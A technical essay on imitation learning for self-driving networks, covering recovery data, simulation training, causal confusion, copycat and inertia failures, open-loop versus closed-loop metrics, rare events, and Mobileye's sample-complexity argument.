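Before Bojarski and colleagues had a car they could steer by computer, they tested their network on a Husky, a small wheeled robot, on a path near their office. According to their 2020 retrospective, the Husky at first followed the path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. They had trained the network with shifted images but no rotated ones, and suspected that the Husky could not correct its direction. A vehicle that starts in the middle of a path but points 2 degrees to one side is about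 a metre off centre after 30 metres. Once they added rotated images, the Husky stayed on the path.

Altered images are easy to make and put nobody at risk. But the engineers had no measurements of the scene's depth, so they treated everything below the horizon as flat ground. This assumption distorts cars, poles and trees, and a network may learn to react to the distortions.

Another method disturbs the car while the expert drives, so that the recording includes real recoveries. Laskey and colleagues add random noise to the expert's commands and adjust the noise level to match the errors the trained robot is likely to make. When four people taught a robot to grasp objects in clutter, this method improved its performance by an average of 62% over plain behaviour cloning.

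The evidence for driving is less clear. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) added brief steering disturbances to 10% of their simulated training data. In an unfamiliar town, this raised the success rate from 4% to 20% for a network trained on one camera, but lowered it from 8% to 4% for a network trained on three cameras. Each evaluation had only 25 journeys, so a single journey changes the success rate by 4 percentage points.

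In *From Pixels to Actions*, Heylen, Iven and colleagues at KU Leuven trained a network on normal laps of a simulated track. It chose the right one of 17 steering ranges 32.5% of the time, averaged over the ranges, but small errors in a sharp bend took the car off the track. A second network, trained only on recordings of a car returning to the middle of the road, had an accuracy of 9.9%, not much better than guessing, yet it kept the car on the track, wobbling gently from side to side. A third network, trained on both kinds of data, drove smoothly.

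The accuracy test used normal laps, so the recovery-only network was bound to score poorly. Heylen and colleagues describe the driving without counting errors, and the comparison covers only one simple track without traffic. But the comparison shows that being able to return to the middle of the road matters more for a network than matching a driver who is already there.

### Practising in simulation

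In a simulator, a network can make mistakes safely, and a program can do the labelling instead of a person. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot, did this with two simulators built from real recordings. One shifts recorded images using estimated distances, and usually works only within about 4 metres of the original path. The other is a world model, a network that generates the next image from earlier images and the car's movement.

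The labels come from a second network that is given a later part of the recording. It predicts how a person would drive from the car's current position to where the recorded car ended up, so it can label positions no driver was ever in. This is close to DAgger with a network as the expert. Goff and colleagues then tested the steering in a different simulator, starting the car slightly out of position.

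| Training | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes completed | Error on recorded driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Own driving, shifted images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Own driving, world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

Of the three networks, the one with the lowest error on recorded driving drove by far the worst. Because all three had the same design, this is unusually good evidence that the other two drove better because they had practiced on their own mistakes. Both of those networks then steered real cars for 500 openpilot users, who had the system on for about half the distance they drove. That figure measures how much people used the system, not its safety, and a conventional system controlled the speed.

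Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's labels with a reward. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) combines it with imitation in a planner that uses maps and the positions of other road users instead of camera images. The planner loses points for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and for abrupt changes in steering or acceleration. It gains points for progress, and 10 for reaching the goal. Zhou and colleagues report that the planner was safer and more adaptable than with imitation alone. However, it loses only one point per time step for touching another vehicle, so the balance between safety and progress depends heavily on numbers the designers chose.

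A simulator can also introduce its own distribution shift if its traffic doesn't react to the car as real traffic does. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) calculates the value of different actions in recorded drives by assuming that everyone else moves exactly as recorded. This makes the calculation much easier, but a network can't learn from these values that another driver may brake or make room when the car pulls out.

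### What a score on recorded driving predicts

Codevilla and colleagues measured how well open-loop scores predict driving performance. They trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator and tested each at several stages of training. In an unfamiliar town, the correlation between mean squared steering error and success rate had a strength of only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had excluded the half of the networks with the largest errors, which tends to weaken a correlation by narrowing the range of the data.

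The correlation rose to 0.54 when the test recordings included steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when they included views from cameras facing left and right. This fits the idea that a network's steering in unusual positions matters most. Even on the ordinary recordings, mean absolute error had a correlation of 0.61, higher than that of squared error.

Constant small errors are probably not the main reason for the weak correlation. Codevilla and colleagues also tried a score that adds up the errors over several steps, which should reveal a steady drift, but it predicted driving no better. They then compared two networks with similar average errors. One completed most of its journeys, while the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A short, large error at a junction barely affects an average over hours of driving.

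Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found the same problem in more complex traffic when they tested 82 variants of a more modern planner in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*. Codevilla and colleagues' two most predictive scores had correlations of about 0.65 with driving quality. In the new tests, the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.56, although Aich and colleagues used a broader measure of driving quality. They got a correlation of 0.69 by giving more weight to errors on images where the network's output was uncertain.

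*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for recent planners. Of seven planners, UniAD predicted paths closest to the recorded ones but had the second-lowest driving score in the CARLA simulator.

The NAVSIM benchmark is a better test than measuring how far a planned path is from the driver's path. It checks a four-second path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Across eight planners, rankings by NAVSIM score and by driving score in CARLA matched closely, with a correlation of 0.90. But eight is a small sample, and there were exceptions, such as SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM and fifth in CARLA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, though they also say that the CARLA results they used score slow driving separately. NAVSIM also replays other road users as recorded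 and never lets the car's errors build up. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* therefore treats NAVSIM scores as proxy evidence and recommends adding a closed-loop test with traffic that reacts.

That survey also points out that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives. An engineer who picks the network with the lowest error may therefore pick one that averages left and right steering.

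### How indecision leads to unfamiliar positions

Averaging also causes distribution shift. In the earlier example, half the drivers steer left and half steer right from 20 metres before an obstacle. With 5 metres to go, all of them are more than a metre to one side. A network that averages their steering keeps the car in the middle, where no demonstrator has been, so it has no examples of what to do next. Steering can't help much by then either, because moving 1.5 metres sideways in the remaining 5 would require a turning radius of about 9 metres, which is too tight for ordinary tyres at 36 km/h.

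Heylen and colleagues saw something similar in the video game GTA V. Their network had learned equally from left and right turns, and at a three-way crossing it drove straight ahead and off the road.

DAgger would partly help by having an expert label the view from the middle, probably with hard braking. It also adds views from slightly left or right, where experts are more likely to agree on a side. But if experts disagree about the view from 20 metres away, squared error still averages their labels. And since even an expert can't undo the mistake at 5 metres, u is large and the linear bound offers little protection.

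Shifted images can create new conflicts between training labels. A driver passing a parked van deliberately keeps the car off centre. An artificially shifted image may look much the same, but its label steers the car back to the lane centre. NVIDIA's engineers largely avoided this conflict in 2016 because they trained only on lane keeping. A single-frame network that also learned to overtake would get both labels for similar views, and might steer back towards the van halfway past it.

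## How a network learns the wrong cues

Even a network that recovers well from small errors may be steering by the wrong cues. The steering label, which Chen and colleagues considered a weak teaching signal, doesn't show whether the driver turned because of the lane marking, the kerb or the car in front. Any feature that correlates with the driver's steering in the recordings helps reduce the training loss, even if the driver wasn't reacting to it.

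The early systems already had this problem. Bojarski and colleagues recall that the DAVE robot often made wrong decisions with the sun in view, and seemed to drive towards the sun whenever it was low on the horizon. They don't explain why, but open ground may usually have been brighter than obstacles in the training images.

NVIDIA's car had a similar problem at a demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017. The engineers had trained the network on recordings of the demonstration course, which they set up during a rainy spell. The driving got worse when the sun came out, and the car failed to stay in its lanes after the fences and banners around the course changed. Retraining with new recordings fixed both problems. The network had probably been using the banners as landmarks, even though they don't determine where a lane is.

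### A cue that works only while a person drives

A banner stays in place when the network takes over the steering, but other cues depend on what the driver does. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

Suppose a driver sees a pedestrian and brakes for four seconds, turning on a brake light that is visible in the camera image. At ten frames per second, the braking lasts 40 frames, and the light is on in all but the first. A network that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in 39 of the 40 frames. When the network drives, nobody presses the brake first, so the light never comes on and the car doesn't stop. This is called causal confusion, where a network learns to act on something that merely accompanies the right action.

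Behaviour cloning learns how often drivers brake in frames where the light is on, which is almost always. To drive well, the network would need to learn how often they would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand. If drivers brake in 5% of all frames, the answer is still 5%, because the light has no influence on them:

$$P(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})\approx 1,\qquad P\bigl(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on})\bigr)=P(\text{brake})=0.05$$

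The "do" means that someone sets the light regardless of what the driver is doing. In general, recordings alone aren't enough to determine the second probability. Someone has to set the light this way, or let the network drive and see what happens. Testing the network on more recordings doesn't help, because the light predicts braking just as well in those too.

More input can make driving worse. If the network can see the dashboard, it can learn to predict braking from the brake indicator light, which only comes on once the driver is already braking. If engineers cover the dashboard, the network has to use another cue, and the best one available is the pedestrian.

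De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the dashboard illustration on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, they showed the player's previous action as a symbol on the screen. Networks that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks that didn't, or failed completely. In *Pong*, the network with the symbol predicted the expert's moves better than the one without it, but scored fewer points when it played.

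Dequan Wang and colleagues compared two driving networks in the video game GTA V. The networks had the same design, but only one received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues infer causal confusion from this pattern, but they didn't check which cue the network used. The size of the difference in collisions is also uncertain, because the figures varied a lot, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55.

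### Why a stopped car stays stopped

The car's speed can mislead a network in a similar way. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) gave its network the speed as an input, because a single image doesn't show whether the car should accelerate or brake to reach the right speed.

Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, then takes half a second to start moving after the driver presses the accelerator. At ten frames per second, the rule "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" is right in 300 of 305 frames. A network that follows this rule stops at its first red light and doesn't start again when the light turns green. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

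The NoCrash benchmark tests driving networks in the CARLA simulator. The car has to complete 25 journeys at each of three traffic levels, both in the town it was trained in and in a new one. The tests use six kinds of weather, two of which don't occur in the training data. A journey fails if the car runs out of time or has a collision above a set force. The older CARLA benchmark counted a journey as a success if the car reached its goal, even if it hit something on the way. In NoCrash, running a red light doesn't end the journey unless it leads to a collision.

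The table gives the percentage of successful journeys. Codevilla and colleagues' own networks learned from 10 hours of driving by a computer program.

| Network | Training town and weather: empty | Regular traffic | Dense traffic | New town and weather: empty | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branched network from 2017 | 79 | 60 | 21 | 24 | 13 | 2 |
| Direct perception (Sauer and colleagues) | 81 | 73 | 42 | 25 | 14 | 10 |
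| Deeper network | 92 | 72 | 28 | 66 | 54 | 13 |
| Deeper network that also predicts speed | 97 | 83 | 42 | 90 | 56 | 24 |

Even the best network failed more than half its journeys in dense traffic. The program that provided the demonstrations never overtook or changed lanes, so the failures can't come from averaging examples of passing on the left and on the right. Many of the failures were ordinary collisions. Codevilla and colleagues attributed a failure to inertia if the car had stood still for at least the last eight seconds, with no attempt to use the throttle.

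The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data. The researchers compared networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of data, and in most conditions the one trained on 10 hours drove best. They argue that extra hours mostly add common situations, including waiting. That is plausible here because all the recordings came from one town with 2.9 kilometres of road. More varied recordings might not have the same effect.

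Chance also had a large influence on how the networks drove. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks on the same data with different random seeds. One often ran into other vehicles, while the other tended to stop even when nothing was in the way. The recordings apparently fit several braking rules, and the random seed helped determine which one a network learned.

A system with a hand-written rule for traffic lights can't learn that stopped cars stay stopped. Codevilla and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but point out that it may not model every obstacle and can't make up for a missed detection. The direct perception system matched their best network in dense traffic in the training town and did worse everywhere else.

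### Repeating the last action

Removing the speed from the input doesn't solve the problem if the network receives several recent frames, because these also show how the car has been moving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that repeat the expert's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues expect this copycat problem when the expert's actions change little from one moment to the next and the input reveals the previous action.

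Researchers trained networks to control six simulated robots from two successive observations, then measured how accurately each action could be predicted from the nine before it. For all six robots, the network's actions were more predictable than those of the expert it had learned from. For the humanoid robot, the squared prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the network. Some networks trained to make a robot run never got it to move.

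In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) found the same behaviour on NoCrash. Their network received the current frame and the six before it, but not the speed. In one case it stopped for a pedestrian and never set off again. In another it drove across an intersection and failed to stop behind a vehicle.

For scenes in which the car was moving and the network had chosen to keep going, they then replaced the six earlier frames with copies of the current one, so that the car seemed to have been standing still. The network now chose to stop in 41% of these scenes, although nothing on the road ahead required it to.

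The earlier frames still improved driving. In dense traffic in the training town, the network with seven frames completed about 34 of 100 journeys, compared with 13 for a network with only the current frame. Without a speed reading, a single frame leaves out so much that the network drives better with the earlier frames, despite the copying.

A network can do well in most tests by continuing the car's recent movement, because drivers usually do the same. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a closed-loop benchmark in which the same one second of history can lead to several destinations. They created about 9,096 scenarios by taking 3,888 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset and adding goals that required a lane change, a turn or driving straight on. The car has to get within two metres of the goal.

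A planner trained by imitation reached the goal in 51% of the original scenes but only 21% of the expanded set. This drop overstates the copycat problem, because the planner wasn't given the goal. It predicted six possible trajectories and followed the most likely one. When Zhou and colleagues made it follow the trajectory that ended nearest the goal, it succeeded in 31% of the scenarios.

Their combination of imitation and reinforcement learning, which does receive the goal, reached 50%. Their figures for these scenarios don't support their description of it as safer than imitation alone. Collisions rose from 16% to 22%, and the share of cars that left the road rose from 9% to 27%. But the share that got stuck fell from 45% to 1%.

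### NVIDIA's misleading simulator

Cues can also come from the engineers' tools. For years, networks that scored better in NVIDIA's simulator also drove better on the road. In mid-2019 the scores were still rising, helped by more training data and changes to the network, but the car's driving on real roads became less stable.

Bojarski and colleagues got their first hint of this problem when some recordings of lane changes were accidentally included in the simulator tests. Networks trained only to stay in their lane made the lane changes perfectly, even though they received no signal that the human driver was about to change lanes.

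The explanation was how the simulator warps recorded frames to match the virtual car's position. The warping assumes flat ground, so a lamp post or a parked car looks distorted when the virtual car is off the recorded car's path, and the distortion shows where the human driver was. The shifted training images had the same distortions, and the correct answer for each was to steer back to the human driver's path. A network could therefore get the right answer by steering to remove the distortion.

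That rule kept the virtual car on the human's path in the simulator, even through a lane change, but it is useless on a real road, where these distortions don't occur. The engineers had unknowingly made the problem worse by keeping changes that raised the simulator score, which favoured networks that used the distortions.

To measure the effect, they drove the same route on the Garden State Parkway twice, first near the left edge of a lane and then near the right edge of the same lane. They ran each network in the simulator on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should take up the same position in the lane both times. The score is

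$$\text{score}=\frac12\left|\frac{y_L-\bar y}{h_L}+\frac{y_R-\bar y}{h_R}\right|\times 100\%$$

Here y is the virtual car's average distance from the lane centre and h is the human driver's, with left counted as positive. The subscripts L and R stand for the left-biased and right-biased recordings, and ȳ is the average of the two y values.

Suppose the human drove one metre left of the centre, then one metre right, and the virtual car drove half a metre left, then half a metre right. Then ȳ is zero and the score is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2, or 50%. A car that copies the human's position exactly scores 100%. A car that always drives 30 centimetres left of the centre scores 0%, because the score measures only how much the recording influences the network, not how well the network drives.

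Networks trained on the human driver's path and tuned for the simulator often scored above 50%, so the engineers switched to lane-centre labels. Human drivers wander around the centre, so with the new labels an undistorted image no longer meant that the car was in the right place. The new networks scored under 5%. Bojarski and colleagues report that these networks drove very well on real roads, but give no figures for this comparison.

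The distortions were probably still a fair guide to the label after the change. If the artificial shifts were still typically twice as large as the drivers' wandering, as in 2016, most of the correction needed for a shifted image came from the shift itself. But the lane markings, unlike the distortions, now determined the label exactly. Removing the obvious distortions would not have been enough, because networks also detected the warping in artificial images of a completely flat world, apparently from differences between pixels too small for people to see.

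### Ways to remove a wrong cue

NVIDIA's remedy worked because the engineers had identified the wrong cue. Other remedies are meant to work even when no one has identified the cue, or to target the previous action in particular.

One remedy is an auxiliary task, an extra output that the network learns alongside its driving commands. In the NoCrash table, the last network also had to estimate the car's speed from the image. This encourages the image-processing part of the network to pick up cues for slowing down or speeding up, such as free space or a traffic light, and makes the network less dependent on the speed reading. Success in the new town rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but hardly changed in regular traffic. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars that failed to restart.

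Chuang and colleagues compared several other remedies in the training town. The figures are journeys completed out of 100, averaged over three networks per method.

| Method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Seven frames, no remedy | 67.1 | 34.1 |
| Randomly dropping earlier frames in training | 70.1 | 35.6 |
| Removing information about the previous action (Wen and colleagues) | 58.0 | 31.2 |
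| Giving more weight to moments when the action changes | 74.4 | 41.9 |
| DAgger | 69.7 | 42.7 |
| Predicting the change in action | 78.1 | 52.0 |

Dropout, which randomly removes part of the input, made little difference here. The network must sometimes work without the history, but it can still copy from it whenever it is present. De Haan and colleagues found dropout more useful in their simple control tasks, though it improved performance in only one of the three Atari games.

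Wen and colleagues' method trains a second network to recover the previous action from the first network's internal features, and trains the first network to make this difficult. The method had worked on simulated robots. Chuang and colleagues think it fails here because camera images are too complex for this kind of training.

Chuang and colleagues' method adds a part that receives all seven frames and learns to predict how much the action will change. If the driver keeps doing the same thing, the right answer is zero whatever the previous action was, so copying that action doesn't help. A second part chooses the action using the current image and what the first part has learned. When they repeated their test with copied frames, this network wrongly chose to stop in 16% of the scenes instead of 41%.

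Another approach is to search for the inputs that matter. De Haan and colleagues trained one network with random parts of its input switched off, then had it play with different parts missing and kept the combination that scored best. In two of the three Atari games, this did as well as a comparable network that had never received the misleading symbol. The search is harmless in *Pong* but unacceptable on a road, because the network also has to act on the bad combinations.

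Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, 2021) used a statistical test on recorded driving to avoid learning the wrong cues. They compressed a bird's-eye view of the traffic into 128 variables and kept only the two whose past values helped to predict the car's speed. In CARLA, this cut failures from inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. Reducing both matters because a car that accelerates more readily gets stuck less but usually crashes more. However, the test identifies true causes only if the data include everything that influences the speed, and no recording of real traffic is guaranteed to do so.

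Feedback from the network's own driving is the most general remedy, because a rule such as "brake when the brake light is on" fails as soon as the network has to act on it. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network in two ways on nuPlan, a benchmark made from recorded city driving. The network receives maps and the positions of other road users instead of camera images. It scored 54 out of 100 with behaviour cloning, and 90 when trained on its own driving in simulation, with a reward for staying close to the human driver's recorded position and speed.

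Part of that gain must come from learning to recover from ordinary errors. But Canevaro and colleagues also tested the planners with and without the car's own speed, acceleration and steering as inputs. This information made planners trained only on recordings perform worse and their own planner perform better, as one would expect if their planner had learned through practice to use the information properly.

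Practice in simulation can't stop a network from relying on a cue that the simulator itself supplies. In NVIDIA's simulator, a network's steering determined what it saw next, but networks that relied on distortions still got excellent scores.

### What recent planners rely on

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much planners need their cameras, using nuScenes, a collection of recordings of real driving. A simple network that received only the car's own motion and a navigation command predicted paths that were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. This was slightly closer than two well-known camera-based planners, VAD (0.37 metres) and UniAD (0.46 metres), which also received the car's motion. Without the motion data, the errors of VAD and UniAD rose to 1.25 and 1.03 metres respectively.

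Li and colleagues also replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones. VAD could no longer detect anything, yet its planned paths hardly got worse. Changing its speed input had a large effect, and at a false reading of 100 metres per second it planned absurd paths. No car in the data drove that fast, so this failure is less worrying than the result with blank images.

The recordings help to explain this, because 74% of them show the car driving more or less straight ahead, where carrying on as before is usually enough. The researchers added a measure of how often the paths crossed the edge of the road, and the simple network did worse on it, at 2.9% of cases compared with 1.6% for UniAD.

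Newer benchmarks are harder to pass this way, but not as hard as their designers intended. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced the camera images of a planner called DrivoR with stored information from earlier drives past the same place. This information showed where the road and the crossings were, but not whether anyone was on them.

| Input to the planner | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive routes completed successfully |
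|---|---|---|
| Cameras and own motion | 93.7 | 30.5% |
| Memories and own motion | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| Own motion only | 72.9 | 2.4% |

On NAVSIM, the planner performs almost as well without seeing the traffic. The test lasts only four seconds and starts with the car's recorded speed and acceleration, which show whether the human driver had already begun to brake for a pedestrian. If the planner has memorized that there is a crossing ahead, it only needs to keep braking. It also drives more cautiously in places that are usually busy. On Bench2Drive, every route starts from a standstill and the planner's own driving affects the situations it faces next, so these advantages mostly disappear.

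A high NAVSIM score is poor evidence that a planner reacts to other road users, and this includes the scores used to compare planners that predict several actions. But planners with cameras don't necessarily ignore the traffic. DrivoR completed three times as many Bench2Drive routes with cameras as with memories, so it clearly used the camera images.

Designers are still trying to reduce planners' dependence on data about the car's own motion. Canevaro and colleagues note that Diffusion Planner, a recent system that generates paths from noise, scores nearly 10 points lower in closed-loop tests when it receives more of this data. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the dependence to the usual design, which mixes the motion data with the view of the scene early. Its planner has a separate branch that plans from the scene without the motion data, and it relies on that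 data much less in tests on nuScenes.

In November 2026, *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* still listed copying the previous action and relying on the car's own motion among the reasons learned planners fail. Some newer planners use models trained on both images and language and do better in closed-loop tests. But *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether these planners have learned what causes a driver to act or have found new shortcuts in the language.

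## Rare situations and how much driving would be enough

Practice in simulation prepares a network only for situations the simulator contains, and others keep occurring on real roads. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. On a residential street, a child may run after it, so the car should slow down. On a motorway, braking hard may cause a worse accident than hitting the ball.

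Situations like this make up the long tail. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they occur regularly. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds and each occurs once in a million kilometres. A car that covers 15,000 kilometres a year encounters any particular kind about once in 67 years, but it encounters one of the thousand about 15 times a year.

Tampuu and colleagues use the ball example to argue against modular systems, whose engineers have to add balls to the list of detectable objects and then decide how much a ball matters on each type of road. An end-to-end network doesn't need such a list, but it does need examples that include balls, and its training has to give those examples enough weight.

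### What a rare event adds to the loss

Suppose one frame in 100,000 shows a hazard, and the curvature the network predicts for that frame is wrong by 0.02. Over 20 metres, that error puts the car 4 metres from where it should be, but it adds only 0.02² / 100,000, or 0.000000004, to the mean squared error. A routine error of 0.001 in all the other frames adds 0.000001, which is 250 times as much. Reducing the routine error by 0.2% would therefore lower the mean squared error by as much as learning to handle the hazard perfectly.

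With unlimited data and a large enough network, the rarity of hazard frames would not matter, because the best output for an image doesn't depend on how common the image is. In practice, the network is finite, training stops at some point, and the data may contain only a handful of hazard frames. Common frames then determine most of the changes to the weights. Tampuu and colleagues warn that a network may get worse at rare, difficult cases as it learns to copy the easy ones more precisely.

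The obvious remedy is to multiply each frame's squared error by an importance weight w:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\bigl(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the hazard frame has a weight of 250 and the others a weight of 1, its error counts as much as all the routine errors together. Hawke and colleagues at Wayve set the weights by dividing the steering range into bins. Each frame's weight was the width of its bin divided by the number of frames in that bin, so a bin's total influence no longer depended on how often people steered that way. They then did the same for speed within each steering bin. According to Tampuu and colleagues, this worked so well that the Wayve team saw no need for further artificial data.

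However, a rare situation doesn't always involve rare steering. If a child is standing at the kerb and the driver carries on straight ahead at a slightly lower speed, the frame may count among the most common ones. Another method gives more weight to frames where the network makes large errors. This can pick out the frame with the child, but it also picks out mislabelled frames. Bojarski and colleagues found that a few mislabelled recordings could cause unexpected failures, so they had their most experienced labellers check every recording where a trained network's output differed greatly from the label.

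Weighting also adds no information. Giving ten frames of a fallen tree a weight of 250 doesn't provide any new examples, and the network may memorise those ten.

### How steering networks fail in unfamiliar conditions

NVIDIA's car had trouble with sunshine and new fences in Las Vegas, even though its training recordings included paved, gravel and grass surfaces and movable construction obstacles. Retraining helped because engineers were there to notice the problem and record the changed course, but most drivers won't have engineers with them when they pass a new fence.

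In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) searched systematically for such weaknesses in three networks that had come second, third and sixth in a steering competition run by the online school Udacity. They altered the test images, for example by changing the brightness, blurring them, or adding artificial rain or fog. The right steering should stay nearly the same after such a change, so nobody has to label the images again. Their program reported an error when the squared difference between the network's steering and the human driver's was more than five times the network's average on the original images.

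DeepTest reported 6,339 errors, of which the researchers judged 130 to be false alarms. Fog caused 4,448 of the errors and rain 741, but 4,112 of the fog errors came from one network, Rambo, and 650 of the rain errors from another, Chauffeur. The two networks had almost the same mean squared error on the original images, 0.05 and 0.06, so the ordinary test did not reveal that Rambo would do badly in fog and Chauffeur in rain.

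The totals depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it from five to ten times the average error cuts the number of rain errors from 741 to 63. The fog and rain came from photo-editing filters, and the networks never steered a car, so the totals are weak evidence about crashes.

Tian and colleagues retrained the third network, Epoch, on some of the altered images. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and did not rise on the original images. But the new test images had the same artificial fog and rain as the training images, so the experiment shows only that a network can learn to cope with a condition that someone has thought to include in its training.

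To find errors nobody had thought of, the program also searched for combinations of alterations that activated parts of the network earlier images had not. Software testers similarly try to run every line of code. It is doubtful whether this covers the situations that matter, because the share of active units correlated with the steering angle at 0.78 in Epoch but only about −0.1 in the other two networks.

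More driving doesn't necessarily help either. In the NoCrash tests, 10 hours of training data usually worked better than 100. Codevilla and colleagues also noticed that their networks reacted better to the vehicle models and colours that were most common in the training data. They give no figures for this, but it suggests that the long tail includes things a human driver wouldn't consider unusual, such as a car in an uncommon colour.

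### The argument that end-to-end training needs too many examples

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argued that an end-to-end system can need exponentially more examples than one built from meaningful parts. Both worked at Mobileye, which makes camera-based driver-assistance systems.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start with checking a finished system. If the highest acceptable failure rate is ε per example and the system fails at twice that rate, testers will see one failure in every 1/(2ε) examples on average. With far fewer examples than that, they will probably see no failures and can't tell this system from an acceptable one. The number of examples needed for the check therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training the system to take several orders of magnitude more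 examples.

A system made of parts may need far fewer. If a car has a camera-based detector and a radar-based one, it overlooks the vehicle ahead only if both miss it. Suppose an accident requires T things to go wrong at once, and write z₁ to z_T for these events. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the events approximately independent if the earlier ones raise the probability of the next by at most a factor c, which is close to 1. Then

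$$P(z_1\text{ and }\dots\text{ and }z_T)\le c^T\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(z_t)$$

In their example, three parts each fail about once in a million cases and c is 1.1. The probability that all three fail together is then at most about 1.3 in 10¹⁸. Testing each part is much easier than observing a joint failure. If none of the three parts fails in a million test examples, their formula gives 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below about 6 in 10¹⁵. If an end-to-end system doesn't fail in a million examples, that shows only that its failure rate is below about 3 in a million.

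Almost all of this advantage comes from the assumption about c. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend it by arguing that vehicles in a dangerous position are close and therefore easier to detect, and that unusual vehicles are more often at the side of the road than directly in front. That is reasonable for most traffic, but failures can have a common cause. If all three parts fail only in the same dense fog, they fail together once in a million cases instead of once in 10¹⁸. Dangerous vehicles can also be hard to detect. In a fatal Tesla crash that Tian and colleagues cite, the camera failed to recognise the truck the car hit, which was white against a bright sky.

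Testing the assumption would take as many examples as testing the two parts together as a single unit. Suppose each part fails once in a million examples. To show that c is at most 1.1, testers would need about 2.7 million failures of the first part, with the second part working every time. Collecting those failures would take about 2.7 trillion examples. The reduction in testing therefore comes from prior knowledge about how the parts fail, and the bound is only as reliable as that knowledge.

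There is a second gap. For a whole system with k parts, where gⱼ is a failure of part j, the bound is

$$P(\text{system fails})\le 2\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(g_j)+P(\text{system fails}\mid\text{every part works})$$

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the last term is close to zero, and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of what it covers. But it also covers every hazard that no part was designed to handle, such as the railings missing from Sauer and colleagues' list of indicators. Many rare situations involve such hazards, and measuring how often they cause a failure again takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε.

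The remaining argument is a good one for redundancy, which doesn't require a modular system. An end-to-end network with a separate emergency brake also fails only when both fail. Bojarski and colleagues similarly recommend using PilotNet alongside diverse, redundant systems.

Later theory on a related problem suggests that the gap need not be exponential. The problem concerns programs that reach an answer by applying the same learned step many times, as language models do when they reason. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the number of steps if the training data show every step, and grows at most linearly if the data show only the final answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the single step is hard to learn but the final answer needs no examples.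 These results are about the number of steps, not about reaching a tiny failure rate, so they don't refute Mobileye's argument.

### What more data has achieved

Recordings of ordinary driving are cheaper than labels for every intermediate concept, so end-to-end systems might make up for needing more examples by simply getting them. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested this with NVIDIA recordings from more than ten countries. They trained the same network on ten datasets, from 16 to 8,192 hours. It predicted a single path for the next three seconds from a camera image, the car's motion and a navigation command. Their main measure was the distance between the predicted and the actual position after three seconds. If the error with 16 hours of data is set to about 1, the error E after x hours follows

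$$E(x)=0.543+1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

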